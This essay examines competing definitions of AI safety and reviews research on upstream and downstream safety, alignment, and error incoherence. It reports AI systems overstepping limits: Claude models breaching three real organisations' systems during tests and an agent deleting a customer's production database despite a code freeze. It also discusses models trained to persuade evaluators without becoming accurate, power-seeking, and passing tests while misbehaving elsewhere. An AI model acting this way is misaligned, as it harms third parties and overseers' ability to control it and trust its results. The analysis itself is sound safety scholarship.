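*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions and defends the broadest, under which AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The main strength of this definition is that much research applies to small and large harms alike, so a field that studied only large harms would miss causes the two share. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, for example, that language models write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contains such material.

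A narrower definition of AI safety covers only catastrophe, usually from future systems. Many researchers describe their work this way, and a 2024 study of the field found that they generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". The best argument for this definition is that catastrophe needs its own specialists. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Markets also give companies little reason to prevent it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an earlier paper by Matheny, who calls extinction risks market failures because people who invest in reducing them get no perceptible benefit. By contrast, a vendor whose legal research tool invents cases can expect to lose customers.

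Others see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. On this view, a project counts as AI safety if it applies that discipline's methods to AI, such as identifying hazards, analysing their risk and designing controls. Engineers have used these methods for decades on harms of every size. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Weidinger and colleagues, who hope that a shared engineering approach will unite researchers on ethical harms with researchers on extreme risks.

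The definitions treat two familiar failures differently.

| Definition | A false citation in a court filing | A deleted production database |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing any harm from AI | Included, because it can cost the client money or the case | Included, even if the owner recovers the data |
| Preventing catastrophe | Excluded, unless the research would also help with far more capable systems | Excluded as a loss, but useful as an example of an agent acting against an instruction |
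| Safety engineering | Included if researchers analyse the hazard and design controls | Included on the same condition, with the agent's write access as an obvious place to start |

The definitions classify research projects rather than failures. For example, a study of how harshly courts should punish lawyers who cite fake cases might reduce harm, but few people would call it engineering.

### The argument for the broad definition

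Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers should follow the broad definition because it best serves the purposes of explaining what the field's central projects have in common and helping to reduce harm. They do not claim that researchers already follow it.

On the first purpose, they make a good case against the catastrophic definition. Much of the field's central work consists of experiments on existing models, including studies of how models resist inputs designed to mislead them and how they arrive at their outputs, and little of it has any special link to catastrophe.

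Their case against the engineering definition is weaker. They say it would exclude proposals to license powerful models, but Leveson treats regulators as controllers, so a licence could be a control in her kind of analysis. They also say that harm from autonomous AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering, yet analysts have applied Leveson's methods to loss of control over advanced AI. Their better example is the philosophical question of whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to harm people, which a hazard analysis could not answer, though the answer might be useful in one.

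For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities that all choose projects by how much harm each project should prevent. One considers every kind of project, one only projects aimed at future catastrophes, and one only engineering projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the unrestricted community would reduce harm most, but this is close to true by definition, because anyone who always picks the most effective project will do at least as well as someone picking from a shorter list.

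Real funders have to guess which projects are effective, and the argument doesn't show that a broader name would improve their guesses. A broader name might bring in useful expertise from people who study bias or misinformation, but it might also let a company present routine quality control as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about the opposite abuse, in which a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of its current products, and both abuses seem likely enough.

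A failure can also belong to AI safety without being a priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on catastrophe should come first if it does the most to reduce harm. They suspect it does not, but give little argument for this. A researcher could therefore accept their definition, agree that false citations are a safety problem, and still give them low priority.

The definition does exclude some research, such as work on how an airline should compensate a customer like Moffatt, which is mainly about justice. The definition is also awkward because it depends on researchers' aims. If two teams wrote identical citation checkers, one to protect clients and the other to increase sales, only the first would be doing AI safety, although a court would care only whether the checker worked.

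### What published research covers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews published research. A search of two academic databases, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers that combined a term for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" and a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

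They sorted these papers by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by system misspecification, which includes getting a system's requirements wrong. The remaining types, from most to least common, were weak enforcement of control, unsafe exploration by agents that learn through trial and error, adversarial attacks, changing conditions and undesirable behaviour. The last group included papers on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the papers that directly discussed existential risk.

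Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology, and that existential risk should not define it. They add that existential risk still deserves serious research.

The review is good evidence that many researchers work on ordinary failures and motivate that work with safety. The ranking is less informative, partly because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. The review also largely omits preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. They counted research on misaligned goals under enforcement of control, so even within the 383 papers, the smallest group does not contain all the work relevant to catastrophe.

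The review's main limitation for specialised applications is that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that concerned one very particular application and offered no broader lessons. They might well have excluded a test of a single legal research tool. The review shows that the field studies ordinary failures of AI methods, but it cannot show how much the field studies finished products.

### Upstream and downstream safety

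Largely separate communities work on the safety of general models and the safety of finished products. McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety. This work concerns what a general model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it, such as whether it could help someone make a bioweapon, automate a cyberattack or escape human control. Suppliers run standard tests, ask experts to look for weaknesses, and set capability levels at which they will add safeguards.

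"Downstream" safety is the safety of a product in the setting where it is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can press. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Examining the robot alone would not show which control matters more.

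Each community can misread the other's results. Safety engineers often aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, whereas tests of general models have found that tens of per cent of attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues note that this rate looks far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on how the model is used. If the phone company's assistant can only read one customer's account, a successful attempt may do no more harm than producing a rude poem. The same attempt could do much more damage with a coding agent that can write to live systems.

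False citations and deleted databases are downstream failures, but the builder could use information about them from the upstream supplier. A supplier might know, for example, how often its model invents a reference when a search returns nothing. McDermid and colleagues want suppliers to describe such tendencies so that analysts can work out their effects in each product. They ask, for instance, whether a driving system that works in France would misread German road signs.

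This exchange works only if there is a downstream analyst. Many people use general models directly, without a builder who has defined the job. More of the risk then has to be addressed upstream, and McDermid and colleagues accept that upstream safety is partly a separate discipline.

### Whether alignment is a safety property

A second dispute is whether alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, is part of safety. Khlaaf argues that it is not a safety property, because human values are a kind of requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what people want from a system, and a system can meet every requirement and still do harm.

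Builders may declare a product safe because it does what they meant it to do. Dobbe similarly complains that the International AI Safety Report confuses reliability with safety. The hospital's missed dose change supports Khlaaf's argument, since the note-taking tool had recorded the new dose exactly as everyone wanted, so better alignment of the model would not have helped. Khlaaf adds that even if developers specify values that include avoiding harm, someone still has to assess unintended risks.

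Alignment researchers can reply that, besides writing requirements, they study whether a trained model learns what its developers required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The requirement was correct, but the agent had learned something else.

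In another experiment in the same report, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right without making it more accurate. This problem could affect the risk assessments that Khlaaf recommends. If a hospital's reviewers judge drafts by how convincing they look, this kind of training would raise the scores without reducing the errors. Misalignment can therefore cause harm and also make the evidence people use to look for harm less reliable.

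Khlaaf is right that an aligned system can be unsafe, but goes too far in saying that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. Preventing a model from learning the wrong rule removes one cause of harm, so that part of alignment research is safety work by Khlaaf's own definition.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The strongest reason to separate ordinary failures from catastrophic ones is that they may have opposite causes. Many alignment researchers worry that an extremely capable system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend and seize power because power is useful for almost any goal, which would not be a mistake in the usual sense.

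Greater reliability would not prevent this and could make it worse. Raising an agent's chance of success at each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 50-step plan from about 61% to about 95%. This helps when the agent is moving a customer to a new tariff, but it also makes the agent more likely to complete a harmful plan.

A false citation looks quite different from an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The model lacks a fact and outputs a guess, which may change the next time. Hate speech and bomb instructions are both harmful text that a user could misuse, so comparing them connects ordinary failures with severe misuse, but not with an agent of this kind.

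Kroll and colleagues found known but neglected hazards behind famous disasters, so they might expect more overlap. Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination also offers a possible common cause, which is that developers wanted truthful answers but rewarded guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same general problem, in which the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, as one way models become misaligned. If both accounts are right, some false citations are mild results of a process that could also produce severe failures.

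Because of this connection, changing how developers reward models might help with both problems. A filter that looks up each case would catch false citations, but it would not change the rewards or whatever else the model learned from them.

In 2020, Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of that time posed no existential risk, but that solutions to those systems' safety problems could help later if they also worked on more powerful systems. They warned that techniques that stopped working as systems improved could create a false sense of security. They also argued that fairness and accountability may become matters of survival if AI systems gain enough influence over the world.

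Whether a safeguard keeps working as agents improve depends on the technique. Denying an agent write access should keep working unless the agent becomes able to get round the restriction. Having a person review every action may stop working much sooner, because a capable agent can act faster than anyone can read. Training an agent to ask when an instruction is unclear might keep working too, but only if the agent still asks when doing so would stop it from finishing the task.

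### Whether errors are consistent or random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct refund deadline is 30 days and two assistants are each wrong by 20 days every time, giving both a squared error of 400. The first always says 50, so it has a bias of 20, no variance and an incoherence of 0. The second says 10 half the time and 50 the other half, so it has no bias, a variance of 400 and an incoherence of 1.

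Most of the tasks needed measures suited to multiple-choice answers or tests of computer code, but the idea is the same. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

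Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, but errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently working against people. If they are right, severe failures would have much the same causes as ordinary ones, and methods for preventing industrial accidents would help prevent both.

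Averaging several answers from o4-mini, a familiar remedy in other work on reliability, reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. This is hard to use with agents, because some of their actions, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that incoherence is only a share of the error, so a very capable model that almost never failed could still have a high score. It adds that incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on model size, and that the small models in the imitation task had high bias because they could not do the task, which is different from having a different goal. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

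In a longer defence in the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the team called the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust. They added that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, so their method did not assume that such models don't exist. That is true if the model pursues the goal during the test, but the method would miss a model that behaved well whenever it was being tested.

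Bias is also poor evidence of a wrong goal. An assistant that gives last year's refund deadline every time has an incoherence of zero, but the cause is an outdated file. A more basic limitation of the study, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that its tasks had well-specified right answers. They expect bias to dominate when developers train capable models towards badly specified goals. The study is therefore decent evidence that current models' errors become less consistent on long tasks, but weak evidence about capable systems that have learned the wrong goal.

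### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the tests gave the models a fictional scenario and asked them to find a secret on another machine. The models should have been isolated but could reach the internet.

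The company had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500.

The setup contained ordinary engineering faults. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Replit's customer had even less protection, because nothing outside the model enforced his code freeze. In both cases, limiting what the software could reach would have protected other people's property or the customer's data, whatever the model did. This supports the view that safety engineers' usual methods also matter for more serious failures.

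But configuration explains only part of what happened. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The misconfiguration gave all three the opportunity, so something else must explain the difference. Anthropic says it does not regard the incidents as operational problems alone. Because the task was to break in, more reliable models might also have done so more often.

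The incidents are weak evidence about specialised products. The testers had asked the models to attack computers, which is not what billing assistants or note-taking tools are asked to do. One model was an internal research prototype. The figure of 1 in 23,500 is the rate at which certain tests went wrong, so a builder can't use it to estimate how often a product would cross a boundary. The incidents also don't establish that any model had a secret goal, because the public accounts are compatible with models that carried on with the testers' task in the wrong place.

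### Funding, incident reports and regulators

If a funder defines AI safety broadly, a grant to reduce false citations may pay for work that a legal software company would have done anyway to keep its customers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that under a narrow definition, two teams could run similar experiments on current models, and only the team that mentions future catastrophe would qualify. Researchers would then have a reason to add speculation to their applications.

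A more useful question is who will pay for the work if the funder does not. Customers pay vendors to prevent many ordinary failures, but some victims are not customers. A patient does not buy the hospital's note-taking tool, and a party to a lawsuit has no say over its opponent's research software. These cases involve, on a smaller scale, some of the same market failure that Matheny saw in extinction risk.

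The definition of AI safety affects which incidents get reported. A scheme limited to catastrophes would omit the Replit deletion, because the customer recovered his data. A scheme covering all harms would receive thousands of reports of false citations, and staff might miss the few most important reports. One compromise would be to require a short form for routine failures and a full investigation whenever a system crosses a limit set by its operators, even if nobody lost anything. Near misses are worth reporting because they prompt others to look for similar problems, as when Anthropic found its six runs only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident.

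The register also needs to allow for unsettled causes. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A researcher who counted causes from that entry would file the case under configuration and miss the part that Anthropic thought operations did not explain.

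Regulators have a different problem, because existing laws divide their responsibilities by industry. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a maritime authority, which can assess AI that plans a ship's route but has neither the legal powers nor the staff to examine risks in other industries. They suggest that national AI regulators oversee direct uses of general models, advise the industry regulators, and watch for failures that could affect several industries at once, such as the booking systems for every form of transport going down together.

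This arrangement would suit a clinical tool better than a coding agent. A health regulator can judge a note-taking tool, and courts already punish lawyers for false citations, but no industry regulator is clearly responsible when a coding agent deletes a small software company's database. The regulators would also have to share information. If one faulty model update caused wrong appointment records at hospitals and wrong payment deadlines at banks, each regulator would see a small, unexplained problem, and only someone who saw both sets of reports would suspect the model.

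### Evidence of a common cause

An experiment could test whether inventing legal cases and crossing forbidden boundaries have a common cause. Researchers could train a copy of a model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, while checking that its general ability stayed the same. They would then give both versions ordinary work, such as legal questions, and tasks in a sealed simulation where the quickest way to finish is to cross a forbidden boundary. If the retrained copy invented fewer legal cases and also crossed fewer boundaries, that would be good evidence of a common cause. The argument for separate fields would be stronger if it invented fewer cases but crossed just as many boundaries.

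Comparing models already on sale would be much less informative. A newer model might do better on both measures because its developers had worked on each problem separately.

The simulated tasks would have to make crossing the boundary fairly tempting. Detecting a fall in crossings from 2% of runs to 1% takes about 2,300 runs with each version, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If crossings were as rare as the incidents in Anthropic's review, detecting a halving would take over a million runs with each version.

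Researchers could also look for the causes of individual failures. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests two tests for when a model makes a harmful choice. The first repeats the task with the relevant warning placed just before the decision. If the model now behaves well, it had probably lost track of information it already had. If it doesn't, the second test gives it an explicit chance to ask for more information. If that solves the problem, the model had failed to look for information it needed. Failures that persist through both tests are more likely to come from what the model has learned to favour. The post predicts that few would persist, but reports no experiment.

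The two tests would work on both a coding agent that deletes a database and a model that leaves its test environment. If reminders and questions prevented most failures of both kinds, the causes would overlap, and builders of ordinary products could teach something useful to people who worry about catastrophe. If reminders and questions prevented most of the deletions but few of the escapes, the two kinds of failure would be only superficially alike.

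Neither result would be final, because the disagreement is partly about systems that do not exist yet, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments with each generation of models. If a remedy reduced both kinds of failure in one generation but only the ordinary kind in the next, it would create the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger described.
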